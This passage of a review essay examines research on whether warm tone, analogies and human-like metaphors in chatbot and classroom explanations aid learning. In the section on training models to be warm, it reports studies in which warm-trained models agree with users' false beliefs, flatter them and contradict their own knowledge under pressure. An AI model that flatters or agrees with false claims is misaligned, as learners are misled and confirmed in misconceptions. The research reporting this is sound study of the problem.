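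The evidence on pronouns may matter less for chatbots than it seems. Chatbots already write "you" and "your" most of the time, so making one warmer usually means adding reassurance and encouragement. Few of the experiments address the effect of adding these to text that is already conversational.

### A lively instructor and a worse test

*Instructors' expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners' prior knowledge is low* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a much less favourable result for video lessons. One instructor recorded two lessons on the classification of vertebrates with the same content. In the expressive video she smiled, looked at the camera, pointed at the slides and varied her voice. In the other she kept a serious face, often looked down and spoke in a monotone without gestures. The expressive video ran for 522 seconds and the other for 455.

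In the first experiment, 227 sixth-graders at a rural Chinese school watched one of the videos. Those with the expressive instructor enjoyed the lesson more (5.50 against 4.80 out of 7) and were more satisfied with it. But they averaged 12.60 out of 18 on the test, while those with the serious instructor averaged 16.04. The difference of 1.118 standard deviations is one of the largest in this literature for a lesson that students liked more but learned less from.

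Wang and colleagues also report that the expressive group found the lesson significantly less difficult, but the averages were 1.93 and 2.15 out of 7, and the published test statistic (t = 0.97) is well within the range that chance produces. The two groups also did not differ in how well they felt they had understood the material, even though one had learned much less.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 175 children at a city school, who knew slightly more about vertebrates beforehand. These children also rated the expressive lesson better, and this time found it clearly easier, but both groups scored about 17.5 out of 18 on the test. Wang and colleagues conclude that expressive teaching harms only learners with little prior knowledge. But the children scored so close to full marks that the test could hardly have shown a difference. The paper also reports a standard deviation of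 about 3, which is mathematically impossible with that average and maximum.

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues assigned three whole classes to each video, so one unusually attentive or disruptive class could account for part of the gap. The result also conflicts with that of Tikochinski and colleagues, who found higher test scores with expressive teachers.

Even if the harm is real, conversational wording could still help. Changing "the lungs" to "your lungs" gives a learner nothing extra to look at or remember. A smiling, gesturing instructor gives children something to watch besides the slides, and children who are new to the material need most of their attention for the slides. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, though they didn't track where the children looked. The learners also differ, and a lively manner that distracts twelve-year-olds might hold an adult's attention.

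The warm explanation of the circuit in the opening section contains both kinds of warmth. "Your battery" takes no extra effort to read, but "You've got this!" adds a sentence with no physics in it. One or two such sentences probably do little harm, but reassurance at every step could make the steps harder to find.

### Do people prefer human-like answers?

Training on ratings will make a model warmer only if raters favour warmth. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) looked for a related preference, for human-like tone, in five large collections of choices between language model answers. These contain hundreds of thousands of examples, too many to score by hand, so the researchers built an automatic measure of human-like tone called HumT.

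HumT relies on GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how probable a piece of text is. It compares the probability of an answer after the words "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

HumT = log (probability with "he said" or "she said" ÷ probability with "it said")

A positive score means the answer sounds more like a particular person talking, as "Hello!" does, and a negative score means it sounds more like an impersonal source, as a string of computer code does.

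In all five collections, the answers people preferred were on average slightly less human-like than the ones they rejected. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries. There, the average rejected answer was about 1.08 times as probable after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said", compared with 1.04 times for the average preferred answer, a difference of 4%. Greetings seemed to be an exception, with preferred answers 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

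Human-like tone is only a partial stand-in for warmth. Cheng and colleagues built a similar measure of warmth by comparing speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with speakers such as "the stranger" and "the examiner". It had a correlation of 0.45 with HumT, so the two measures share only about a fifth of their variation. HumT correlated much more strongly with social closeness, at 0.87. Preferred answers also scored lower on the warmth measure, but a later study found problems with that measure.

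An answer can also sound human without being friendly. When a user asked how old the model was, one model answered "i am 30 years old". The user preferred another model's answer, which said it was an AI with no physical form. The first answer is more human-like, but it's also false, which could explain the choice. Many of the rejected answers in the paper's examples came from weaker models, so people may have been choosing better content that happened to have a cooler tone. HumT also scores only the first 300 characters, so it would count "Happy to help!" at the start of a long answer but not any encouragement at the end.

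Cheng and colleagues then deliberately made a small model sound less human-like by training it on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one. Annotators preferred the new model's answers for 40% of prompts and the original's for 36%, a difference that chance could explain. Some who chose the original called it "friendly" or "engaging", while others liked the new model because it was "less wordy". A third model, trained on 500 preference pairs picked without regard to tone, also became less human-like than the original, so preference training doesn't automatically make a model more human-like, at least with these raters.

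Most of these prompts were ordinary requests, and a student who has just failed a test might value encouragement more than someone who wants a configuration file. AI raters may also rate answers differently from people. RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, includes a pair in which the supposedly better answer opens with "Sure, I can help with that!" and the worse one answers the question directly.

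A conversational tone can influence people even when they don't choose that tone. Researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The study measured trust, not learning, but misplaced trust is a bigger problem for a learner if the warmer chatbot also makes more mistakes.

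### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style. According to the instructions published in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), GPT-4o had to preserve every fact while adding reassurance, an inclusive "we", and words that acknowledged and validated the user's feelings. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten answers.

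They tested the original and warm models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with the smallest increase on trivia (4.9) and the largest on medical questions (8.6). When users included a false belief in the question, such as "I think the answer is London" about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

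One sample answer from a warm model shows how friendliness and agreement can get confused. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the model apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The user hadn't suggested anybody, and the correct answer is Alex Salmond.

For a learner, agreement with false beliefs is probably the most serious of these faults. A student who writes "I think the first bulb uses up some of the current" has revealed a misconception that a good explanation should correct. If the model agrees, the student may become more confident in that belief. The experiment doesn't show this, because it had no learners and measured only errors and agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they trained their models to imitate rewritten answers and didn't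 use preference training.

Extra training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and stayed below those of the warm models.

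Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that training on conversations caused much of the loss in accuracy. Using 15,870 conversations and three small models, they added a control that the earlier study lacked, training on the same kind of conversations with the original answers unchanged. Accuracy on the trivia, falsehood and medical tests fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original answers and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the average loss. Shi and colleagues think accuracy fell because long chats prepare models poorly for single factual questions.

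This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully explain why the cold models did so well. A cold rewrite might protect accuracy by stripping an answer down to its facts. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones exaggerates the harm from warmth. Alternatively, training on chats may do less harm to larger models. Shi and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, and the cold models were all bigger. Training the original five models on the untouched answers would help decide between these explanations.

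Shi and colleagues also have evidence that a warm tone alone can make a model's answers worse. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, with no training, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised a small Llama model's score in mathematics but halved its score in medical reasoning. They also compared models trained to be warm everywhere with models trained to match their tone to the subject. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm version was less honest in all six comparisons.

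In one test, the automatic warmth measure used by both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues agreed with people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues also checked with human raters that their trained models sounded warmer. The result casts more doubt on the claim that people prefer less warm answers, because that claim depends on the measure alone.

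GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when its instructions told it to be warm only in response to feelings and direct about facts. A tutor with these instructions could reassure a frustrated student and still say plainly that bulbs don't use up current.

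## Analogies

An analogy explains something unfamiliar (the *target*) through the relations it shares with something familiar (the *source*). Readers seem to like analogies. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which students found science texts with analogies more interesting, more enjoyable and easier to understand than texts without them. It calls the evidence on learning mixed, with modest gains in some experiments and no clear advantage in others. The effect on learning depends largely on how well readers know the source and how much help they get in applying it.

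### How an analogy teaches

According to the theory of *structure mapping*, people understand an analogy by matching objects that play the same part in two systems. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, illustrate it with the comparison of an atom to the solar system. A reader pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. The reader then assumes that relations between the sun and the planets also hold between the nucleus and the electrons:

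orbits (planet, sun) → orbits (electron, nucleus)

Properties of a single object stay behind. The sun is yellow and hot, but nobody who understands the analogy concludes that a nucleus is.

Readers don't carry over every relation either. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, yet people apply only "heavier" to the nucleus. Gentner and Gentner explain this by *systematicity*, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass helps determine how strongly two bodies attract each other and which orbits the other, while temperature doesn't affect the orbit.

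Connected relations let a reader work out things that aren't in the explanation. The gravitational force between two masses m and m′ at a distance R is F = Gmm′/R², where G is a constant. If the force falls while the masses stay the same, the distance must have grown. The electrical force between two charges also falls with the square of the distance, so the same reasoning works for the atom. But each conclusion is tentative until the reader checks it against what is known about atoms. Beginners often can't do this, so they can accept a bad inference as easily as a good one.

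### The water ring, relation by relation

The water-pipe explanation of the circuit matches the pump with the battery, the pipe with the wire, the narrow stretch with the bulb, and the flow of water with the current. The table lists the inferences a reader might draw from the analogy and the wrong answer to expect from each mistaken one.

| In the water ring | In the circuit | Does it carry over? | Wrong answer to expect |
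|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger pump moves more water | A higher voltage drives more current | Yes | None |
| A second narrow stretch reduces the flow everywhere | A second bulb reduces the current everywhere | Yes, if the reader knows this about water | "The current is lower only at the bulbs" |
| The same amount of water passes every point each second | The current is the same at every point | Yes, if the reader knows this about water | "The second bulb is dimmer than the first" |
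| Some pumps push out the same amount of water whatever the pipes are like | The current from a battery depends on the circuit | No | "Adding a second bulb leaves the current unchanged" |
| Water spills out of a cut pipe | Current stops when someone cuts the wire | No | "A bulb between the battery and the cut stays lit" |
| An empty pipe has to fill before water reaches the far end | The wire is full of movable electrons from the start | No | "The bulb nearer the battery lights first" |

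Only the second row of the table helps with the second-bulb question. The plain version contains the same rule about total resistance, but the reader has to apply it without a picture.

Some of the wrong answers come from real differences between water and electricity. Others come from mistakes about water, which a writer could easily overlook. In *Current only slows down at the resistor*, Taber describes Amy, a Year 10 pupil at an English school whose teachers had taught her to think of current as flowing water. Amy misunderstood how water behaves in a circuit of pipes, and she reasoned soundly from that mistake to the conclusion that current slows down only at the resistor.

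Picturing a battery as a pump that always delivers the same flow leads to the belief that a battery supplies the same current to every circuit, which was the most persistent error Engelhardt and Beichner found in their interviews. Students may well form that belief without the analogy, but an explanation that says only "the battery is like a pump" doesn't rule it out.

### Flowing water and moving crowds

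People often say that electricity "flows." Gentner and Gentner set out to test whether people actually reason with such analogies or only talk that way. If they only talk that way, an analogy would make an explanation pleasant to read without affecting what readers believe. To test this, Gentner and Gentner looked for questions that different analogies should lead people to answer differently.

Besides water, the analogy people most often came up with in interviews was a moving crowd. In this analogy, current is the number of people who pass a point each second, voltage is how hard they push, and a resistor is a barrier with a narrow gate. Gentner and Gentner asked how the current changes when a circuit with one battery and one resistor gets a second battery or resistor, in series or in parallel (on separate branches).

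| Added to the circuit | Current | With water in reservoirs | With a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A battery in series | Doubles | One reservoir on top of another: twice the height, so twice the pressure | No obvious counterpart |
| A battery in parallel | Stays the same | Two reservoirs side by side: same height, so same pressure | No obvious counterpart |
| A resistor in series | Halves | Two obstacles: less flow | Two gates in a row: fewer people get through |
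| A resistor in parallel | Doubles | Easy to misread as two obstacles, so less flow | Two gates side by side: twice as many people get through |

People who think of water should therefore do better on battery problems, and people who think of crowds on resistor problems. One interviewee who used water wrongly predicted that two parallel resistors would reduce the current. Within a few minutes, after the experimenter suggested a crowd, the same person pictured two gates in an arena and correctly concluded that twice as many people could get through.

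In the first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics answered the four questions and then said how they had been thinking about electricity. Seven had consistently thought of a fluid and answered two questions about water correctly, and eight had consistently thought of moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries and the moving-objects group on resistors. Gentner and Gentner call this statistically significant, but their F of 4.53 (with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom) is just under the usual threshold of 4.67. The students had also chosen their own analogies, so some other difference between the groups might explain their answers.

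The second experiment tested whether teaching people an analogy has the same effect. Eighteen students read about Ohm's law, I = V/R, together with a one-page account of one of three models. Two models used water, with a pump as the battery in one and a reservoir in the other. In the third, a crowd of mice ran through gates while a loudspeaker broadcast encouragement. The table gives the share of each kind of answer.

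| Answer | Mice (7 people) | Pump (6) | Reservoir (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current at least as high as with one resistor | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current higher than with one, marked on a scale | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: same voltage as with one battery | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Correct answers about flow in the source itself (mice or water) | 32% | 42% | 35% |

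The mice analogy helped people with resistors, as predicted. The difference was significant, at 93% against 63% for the two water groups combined, but the researchers counted "the same current" as a success, although the right answer is "more". When people marked the amount of current on a scale, the mice group's lead on the right answer could have been due to chance.

The prediction about batteries was wrong. The reservoir group did no better than the others, and when people marked the voltage on a scale, the mice group did significantly better than either water group. This may be because the reservoir group had little useful knowledge of water to apply to batteries, since only about a third of their answers about reservoirs were correct (last row of the table). In later interviews, even college-educated people said that water leaves the source fast and strong and weakens along the pipe,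 with a sharp drop at the narrow part, and they described current the same way. This is close to the belief that the first bulb uses up current, and the water analogy can't correct that belief in people who think the same about pipes.

The study's groups were very small, and it had no ratings and no group that learned without an analogy. It shows that an analogy can change how people reason about a circuit, for better or worse, but not that people learned more from any of the three models than they would have from a plain explanation.

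### When one analogy is all that remains

An analogy can leave readers with too simple a picture even when they know its source well. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) discusses medical students, who often learn about blood circulation by comparing it with household plumbing. The comparison explains resistance, since narrow vessels slow blood as narrow pipes slow water. But two other things also oppose the flow: the vessels stretch, and the heart has to speed the blood up again at every beat. The students tended to ignore both or treat them as further kinds of resistance.

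The students knew that blood vessels stretch, but when they thought about what opposes the flow, they used only ideas from the plumbing analogy. Spiro and colleagues call this the "reductive force" of an analogy, meaning that learners treat the part of a subject that the analogy covers as the whole subject. This happened even when teachers and textbooks had pointed out the analogy's limits.

Their most serious example concerns heart failure. When researchers stretch a single muscle fibre in the laboratory, the force it can produce rises, levels off and then falls. The output of a living heart also rises and levels off as the heart fills with more blood, but it doesn't then fall. Many students assumed that the two curves matched all the way and concluded that a heart fails because too much blood has overstretched it. According to Spiro and colleagues, the heart fails because the mechanism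 that activates its muscle breaks down, and only then becomes enlarged in response. Some doctors made the same mistake as the students, and it also appeared in some medical textbooks.

Spiro and colleagues describe eight ways in which analogies can mislead, one of which involves a single word. Doctors call the stretchiness of a blood vessel its "compliance", and some students took the word in its everyday sense, imagining that vessels surrender to the blood or obey orders from the nervous system.

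The evidence comes from open-ended discussions with students, and the report gives no figures for how common each mistake was. The researchers also didn't compare these students with others who had learned without analogies, who might have understood even less. Some of the misleading analogies came from the students rather than the teaching. Most people who compared the heart with a single fibre had come up with the comparison largely by themselves, so textbooks without analogies would not have prevented the mistake.

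Spiro and colleagues want teachers to keep using analogies. They accept that a single good one helps beginners, and that simplification does little harm to people who will never study the subject further. The harm comes later, when a learner needs what the analogy left out. A rating collected straight after a first explanation would miss this harm, as would most tests.

### What makes an analogy work

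Teachers can tell learners where an analogy breaks down, add a second analogy or guide learners through the comparison. Experts disagree about how much it helps to state an analogy's limits. Gray and Holyoak (2021) think comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen is valuable if the instructor recognises the comparison's shortcomings, such as the fact that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two. In their view, the comparison emphasises the most important relations and leaves out distracting detail. Spiro and colleagues found that learners gradually forget warnings but remember the core of the analogy. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an instructor who knows the weak points can also notice when one misleads a student, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer alone has only the written warning.

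Spiro and colleagues therefore recommend a second analogy that correctly shows what the first leaves out or gets wrong. For circuits, a teacher could use reservoirs to explain batteries and gates to explain resistors. Two analogies give learners more to keep track of, so Spiro and colleagues suggest combining the analogies in one picture and using only the parts that the current problem needs.

Richland and Zhao (2026), in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider body of research. They report that carefully aligned comparisons between several examples are particularly effective at changing learners' ideas and helping them apply what they know to new problems. A single, very concrete analogy may help people make sense of a topic at first, but it is more likely to mislead them and is often less useful for new problems. They also warn that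 learners may not form the picture the teacher has in mind.

Guided comparison has done well in real classes. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues (2017) tried to teach university students how long the Earth's history is. A common analogy fits that history into a 24-hour clock, but because hours are equally long, students may wrongly conclude that geological periods are too. Resnick and colleagues used a one-metre ruler instead. Students first laid out their own lives along it, then a human lifespan of 75 years, then American history, and so on through ten time lines. The last covered the full 4.6 billion years, with a human lifespan taking up about 16 billionths of a metre. On each new line, students marked where all the earlier ones would begin, and their mistakes were corrected.

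In the first of two experiments, 49 students did the ruler exercise and 58 did a standard one on the ages of rock layers, with random assignment. The ruler group understood the lengths of geological time better. The standard exercise also represented time as distance, so the experiment compared a carefully guided analogy with a more ordinary one. It also can't separate the benefit of the ruler from that of the corrections. It measured learning but not whether students liked the exercise, which involved a lot of arithmetic.

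*The Effects of Learning Transfer on Clinical Performances Among Medical Staff* (Tung, Xu and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment by Kulasegaram and colleagues in which 90 first-year psychology students studied three ideas from physiology. All the students got an expert's standard explanation, and some also got an analogy that brought out the underlying principle. A week later, the analogy group scored higher on problems very different from those they had practised (0.91 against 0.77) but lower on similar ones (0.99 against 1.21). In a second experiment with 40 students, the groups did not differ on a multiple-choice test of recall, but the analogies led students to sort new problems by their underlying principle.

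If this pattern is general, whether an analogy seems to work depends on the test. An analogy could show no benefit on a quiz about what the text said but a clear benefit on a question like the one about the second bulb. The exact figures are uncertain, however, because the study lost 17 participants before the delayed test.

An analogy can also succeed by aiming at one particular misconception. Dupin and Johsua (1989) found that many students thought a bulb used up current, and many still did after seeing that the current was the same on both sides. According to TIE, a publication for international schools, an analogy with a train on a circular track was more persuasive. The carriages are coupled, so none can disappear at an obstacle, and whatever slows one slows them all. A water analogy is less helpful here because it is easy to imagine some water getting lost on the way.

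### Familiar comparisons and the feeling of understanding

Most textbook analogies come with much less support. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, cite a count of 874 analogies in seven sets of introductory teaching materials. In 81% of cases, the text compared the geology to something familiar without explaining how the two corresponded.

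Griffin and colleagues suspected that such bare comparisons make a new topic feel familiar without conveying knowledge of it. For example, a reader who has seen oil float on vinegar may feel familiar with magma after learning that it rises through rock like oil in salad dressing. Other research has found that people greatly overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as toilets and sewing machines, so readers may not understand the familiar half of the analogy well either.

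In the first experiment, 61 students read 37 short statements about geology. Half the students saw each statement with a brief analogy and half without. The students rated how likely they were to understand a short text on the idea, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. No statement had a lower average with its analogy. The analogies made the statements harder to read and about nine words longer, which should have lowered the ratings.

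This experiment had no test, so it could not show whether the extra confidence was justified. In the second experiment, 54 other students read six textbook passages of about 1,000 words that contained the same statements, again with or without the analogies. After each passage, they predicted how many of five questions they would get right. The predictions were almost identical in the two groups. Overall test scores did not differ reliably either. On two of the six topics, students who had read the analogies scored about half a standard deviation lower, though the evidence for each drop was borderline.

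The analogies made single statements seem easier but had no such effect on whole passages. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the rest of a long passage overwhelms the effect of the familiar comparison, and that students who only skim a textbook may respond more like the people in the first experiment. Many chatbot answers are much shorter than 1,000 words, so the first result may apply better to them, but this is an untested guess.

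In a later poster from the same research group, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that simple analogies did raise students' judgments of their understanding without improving the understanding itself. The study used passages of similar length on six geoscience topics. Elaborating the analogies with images improved both students' understanding and their ability to judge it. Because the two studies used similar materials but got conflicting results, the effect on whole passages remains uncertain.

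An analogy can also make it harder for readers to tell which topics they have understood. In the first experiment of *When Analogies Harm*, 83 students read five science texts, predicted their scores and took a test on each. The analogies changed neither the average prediction nor the average score. But some of the students who read the analogies judged their understanding by superficial signs, such as how interesting a text was. They were worse at picking out the topics they knew best than those in the same group who asked themselves whether they could explain the process. A rater who tries to explain the topic before scoring an explanation of it may therefore give a more useful score than one who goes by a first impression.

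For the next experiment, Wiley and colleagues dropped an analogy that hadn't helped and moved the rest from the start of the text to next to the science they explained. With these changes, students who read the analogies did better on the tests, though a rater might hardly notice where a paragraph was placed.

### Analogies by GPT-4o

A language model can produce an analogy for almost anything in seconds, so readers may soon get far more analogies than textbooks gave them. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, tested whether analogies written by GPT-4o helped students at a Chinese high school. They chose ten ideas from physics and biology textbooks and had the model write three analogies for each. Following principles from education research, they told it to use familiar objects that differed from those in the scientific idea but were related to each other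 in similar ways.

Only 16 of the 30 analogies were correct. In some, everyday objects behaved in impossible ways. In others, the comparison misrepresented the science, or the same object stood for different things at different points. The researchers added four rules against these errors and tried again, but the share of correct analogies stayed at 53%. They then had GPT-4o choose the best of its three attempts for each idea, and 6 of the 10 it chose were correct, which is little better than picking at random.

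All five chosen biology analogies were sound. Of the five in physics, three were wrong, one was an example rather than an analogy, and one was correct but required students to imagine something that doesn't exist. The researchers think biology is easier because its structures have visible functions that resemble everyday ones, while much of physics consists of mathematical relations with no everyday counterpart. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer outright errors.

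Shao and colleagues tested sound analogies for blood sugar regulation and the immune response, the imaginative one for wave-particle duality (the idea that light and matter behave as both waves and particles), and a faulty one for nuclear fission and fusion. They randomly divided 49 students aged 15 to 17 into two groups. Both groups got textbook explanations of the four ideas, none of which they had studied before, and one group also got the analogies. The students could consult this material during the test, which gave them 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The results exclude five students who left too many questions blank, leaving 22 in each group.

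| Subject or question | Accuracy with analogies | Confidence with analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 10 questions | Higher (p = 0.042) | Higher |
| Physics, 10 questions | No significant difference | Higher |
| Wave-particle duality, 5 questions | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.025) |
| One question on blood sugar | No difference (p = 1) | Higher (p = 0.034) |

The gain in biology is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers separately tested the two subjects, the four ideas and the individual questions, and a p-value of 0.042 would not remain significant after a standard correction, even for just the two subjects. Students who had the analogies said the textbook's biology explanations were long, and one used the analogies to get an overview and find the key terms. A plain summary might have served the same purpose.

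The wrong analogy for fission and fusion did not help on any of its five questions, though some students noticed that it was faulty. A sound analogy for the immune response did more visible harm. On one question, the share of correct answers was 0.27 lower with the analogy, or about six students out of 22. The textbook explains that B cells and similar cells recognise foreign substances, and that plasma cells then release antibodies to eliminate them. The analogy covered only the plasma cells, and some students concluded that plasma cells do the recognising. Two of those interviewed said they had read the analogy first and not gone back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. Spiro and colleagues described this reductive force of analogies, and here it appeared within half an hour. This was only one question out of 20, and some differences of that size will arise by chance, but the students'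 wrong answers match the missing step exactly. Better models may not fix this problem, since every analogy leaves something out.

Confidence and accuracy were barely related across all four ideas and both groups, with correlations no larger than 0.2. In physics, the analogies made students more confident but had no measurable effect on their answers. However, the students rated confidence in their own answers, not the clarity or helpfulness of the analogy, and an explanation can make a student confident even if the student finds it badly written. The students also kept the pages throughout, so the study tested how well they could use the material, not whether they remembered it later.

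Analogies did better when teachers used them. In a one-week study at the same school, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught two classes of 25, using analogies from GPT-4o in one and teaching as usual in the other. The teachers used six of the 13 analogies that Shao and colleagues gave them, and rewrote three of those six. The physics teacher replaced the pieces of a jigsaw with the pixels of a screen, which students know better. The biology teacher rejected a comparison of an enzyme's work to a high-speed lift because students were also learning about proteins that carry things, as a lift does. A clumsy analogy between protein formation and mixing building materials gave the same teacher the idea for a better one about knocking down the walls between classrooms.

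Both teachers thought the class with analogies did better. In physics, it scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment. The physics teacher attributed the gap to the hardest questions, on which students in the other class confused average velocity with velocity at a given moment. The biology teacher saw no difference on simpler topics. These are the teachers' own reports on one class each, and they knew which class had the analogies. The physics teacher also said he could tell "from the students' eyes" that they were paying closer attention, but the Harvard students who enjoyed their lectures probably looked just as attentive.

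AI might also help trainee teachers write more detailed analogies. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Preservice Science Teachers' Analogical Reasoning* (Zorlu, 2026) compared 62 trainees in Türkiye who used AI with 71 who did not. Those who used AI produced detailed analogies with pictures more often. Zorlu analysed the designs but did not test them on pupils, so it is unclear whether pupils would learn more from them.

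Shao and colleagues suggest using teachers' feedback to train a reward model for analogies. Teachers would catch errors that students miss, such as the faulty account of fission. But when six teachers tried a tool that generated analogies, the biology teacher saved some imperfect ones so that students could practise finding the mistakes. Another teacher saved examples that weren't analogies at all, to use in quiz questions. A reward model trained on "useful" ratings like these could favour flawed analogies, unless teachers also recorded what each example was useful for.

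### Which claim does this support?

The evidence on analogies suggests that people are poor judges of how much they have learned. In the test by Shao and colleagues, confidence rose whether or not accuracy did. This evidence bears only indirectly on how raters judge explanations, because most of these studies asked people about their own understanding or answers, not about the quality of the explanation.

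Raters plausibly reward bare comparisons, such as one between magma and salad dressing, without learning more from them. Griffin and colleagues found higher ratings for such comparisons in one experiment and no gain in learning in another. But the ratings were for single statements, the tests followed long passages, and 54 students are too few to rule out a small benefit. The claim is wrong for analogies in general. Learners can do better on new problems when they understand the source of the analogy and get help applying it, so raters who favour such an analogy are rewarding good teaching.

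The strongest claim, that raters reward features that harm learning, has only suggestive evidence. On weathering, one of the six geology topics, students who had read the analogies did worse on the test than those who had not, but predicted slightly higher scores. One such result among six topics is weak evidence, and the students were not comparing two explanations.

The argument's third premise, that approachable features add nothing to learning, is therefore false for some analogies but may be true for others. Whether raters can tell the two kinds apart is what matters for training. An explanation that works through the correspondence between water and current is longer and more demanding than one that only says current is like water. None of these studies had people choose between two such explanations.

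## Metaphors that give things human motives

A chemistry teacher who says that an atom "wants" a full outer shell is also using something familiar to explain something strange. Students already know what wanting is like, so the explanation can be short. But they may accept the want as the cause and never ask what moves the electron. There is fairly good evidence that young children take human-like descriptions of animals partly literally. The evidence on university students is weaker, and few researchers seem to have asked whether raters favour such wording.

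### Four phrases and what they claim

An *anthropomorphic metaphor* describes the thing being explained as if it had wants, knowledge or intentions, as in "the atom wants an electron." It differs from warmth, which is directed at the reader, as in "don't worry, this puzzles everyone." It also differs from an analogy with its matching parts spelled out, because the writer doesn't explain what in the atom corresponds to a person's wanting, so a reader can't check the comparison.

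These metaphors are harder to separate from *teleology*, which explains something by its purpose or by what it does. "The heart has valves to stop blood flowing backwards" is a good explanation that gives a purpose without implying a mind. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that natural selection itself explains features by what they do, and that students go wrong when they assume the features were designed.

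The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain a complicated system: by its physical causes, by what it is designed to do, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and intentions. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, further divides agents into those that only pursue goals and those that also hold beliefs, which can be false. The phrases in the table differ in how much of a mind they imply.

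| Phrase | What it adds | Plain version | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The atom wants a full shell" | A goal | Reactions tend to leave atoms such as sodium and chlorine with full outer shells, because electrical attraction makes that arrangement lower in energy | A sodium atom seems to give up its electron willingly, but pulling the electron off takes energy |
| "The selfish gene" | A motive | Gene variants that get copied more often become more common | Genes, or the people who carry them, seem to act selfishly |
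| "The thermostat thinks it is cold" | A belief | The sensor is below the set temperature, so the switch turns the heating on | Very little |
| "Bacteria learn to resist the drug" | An ability to learn | The drug kills most of the bacteria, and the few that were already resistant multiply | Each bacterium seems to change in response to the drug |

The thermostat metaphor is the safest of the four. Engineers built the thermostat for a purpose, and treating it as if it had beliefs even gives correct predictions. If someone puts a lamp next to it, it will "think" the room is warm and leave the heating off. The phrase about bacteria is the most likely to mislead, because it describes the outcome correctly but gets the process wrong.

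### The bacteria that needed to change

Suppose a dish holds a million bacteria, and ten of them happen to carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic. When someone adds the drug, the other 999,990 die and the ten survivors start dividing. After 17 doublings there are more than a million bacteria again, nearly all of them resistant. The population has changed, but the drug didn't make any of the original ten resistant.

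A student who thinks that bacteria adapt because they need to will also expect the dish to fill up with resistant bacteria. A teacher could expose the mistake by asking about a second dish in which no bacterium carries the mutation. Those bacteria need protection just as badly, so the student should predict that they will adapt too, but they will die unless a protective mutation arises by chance in time. The student should also predict that no bacteria in the first dish were resistant before the drug arrived, since they had no need to be, but some were.

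The student may not notice that anything is missing. *The role of anthropomorphisms in students' reasoning about chemical structure and bonding* (Manneh, Hamza and colleagues, 2018) quotes the chemistry education researcher Vicente Talanquer, who calls such explanations "a cognitively cheap way of satisfying a need for explanation". People who watched the faulty video about force were just as satisfied with their understanding as those who watched the correct one.

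In *Effects of Reading Interventions on Student Understanding*, Pickett, Nielson and colleagues tested whether wording makes this misconception more common. They gave each of 64 advanced biology students one of three short texts on antibiotic resistance. Before and after reading, the students said whether they agreed that individual bacteria "develop mutations in order to become resistant to an antibiotic and survive".

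| Text | Students | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scientific wording | 17 | 59% | 59% |
| Wording that suggests a purpose | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Describes the misconception and corrects it | 27 | 56% | 37% |

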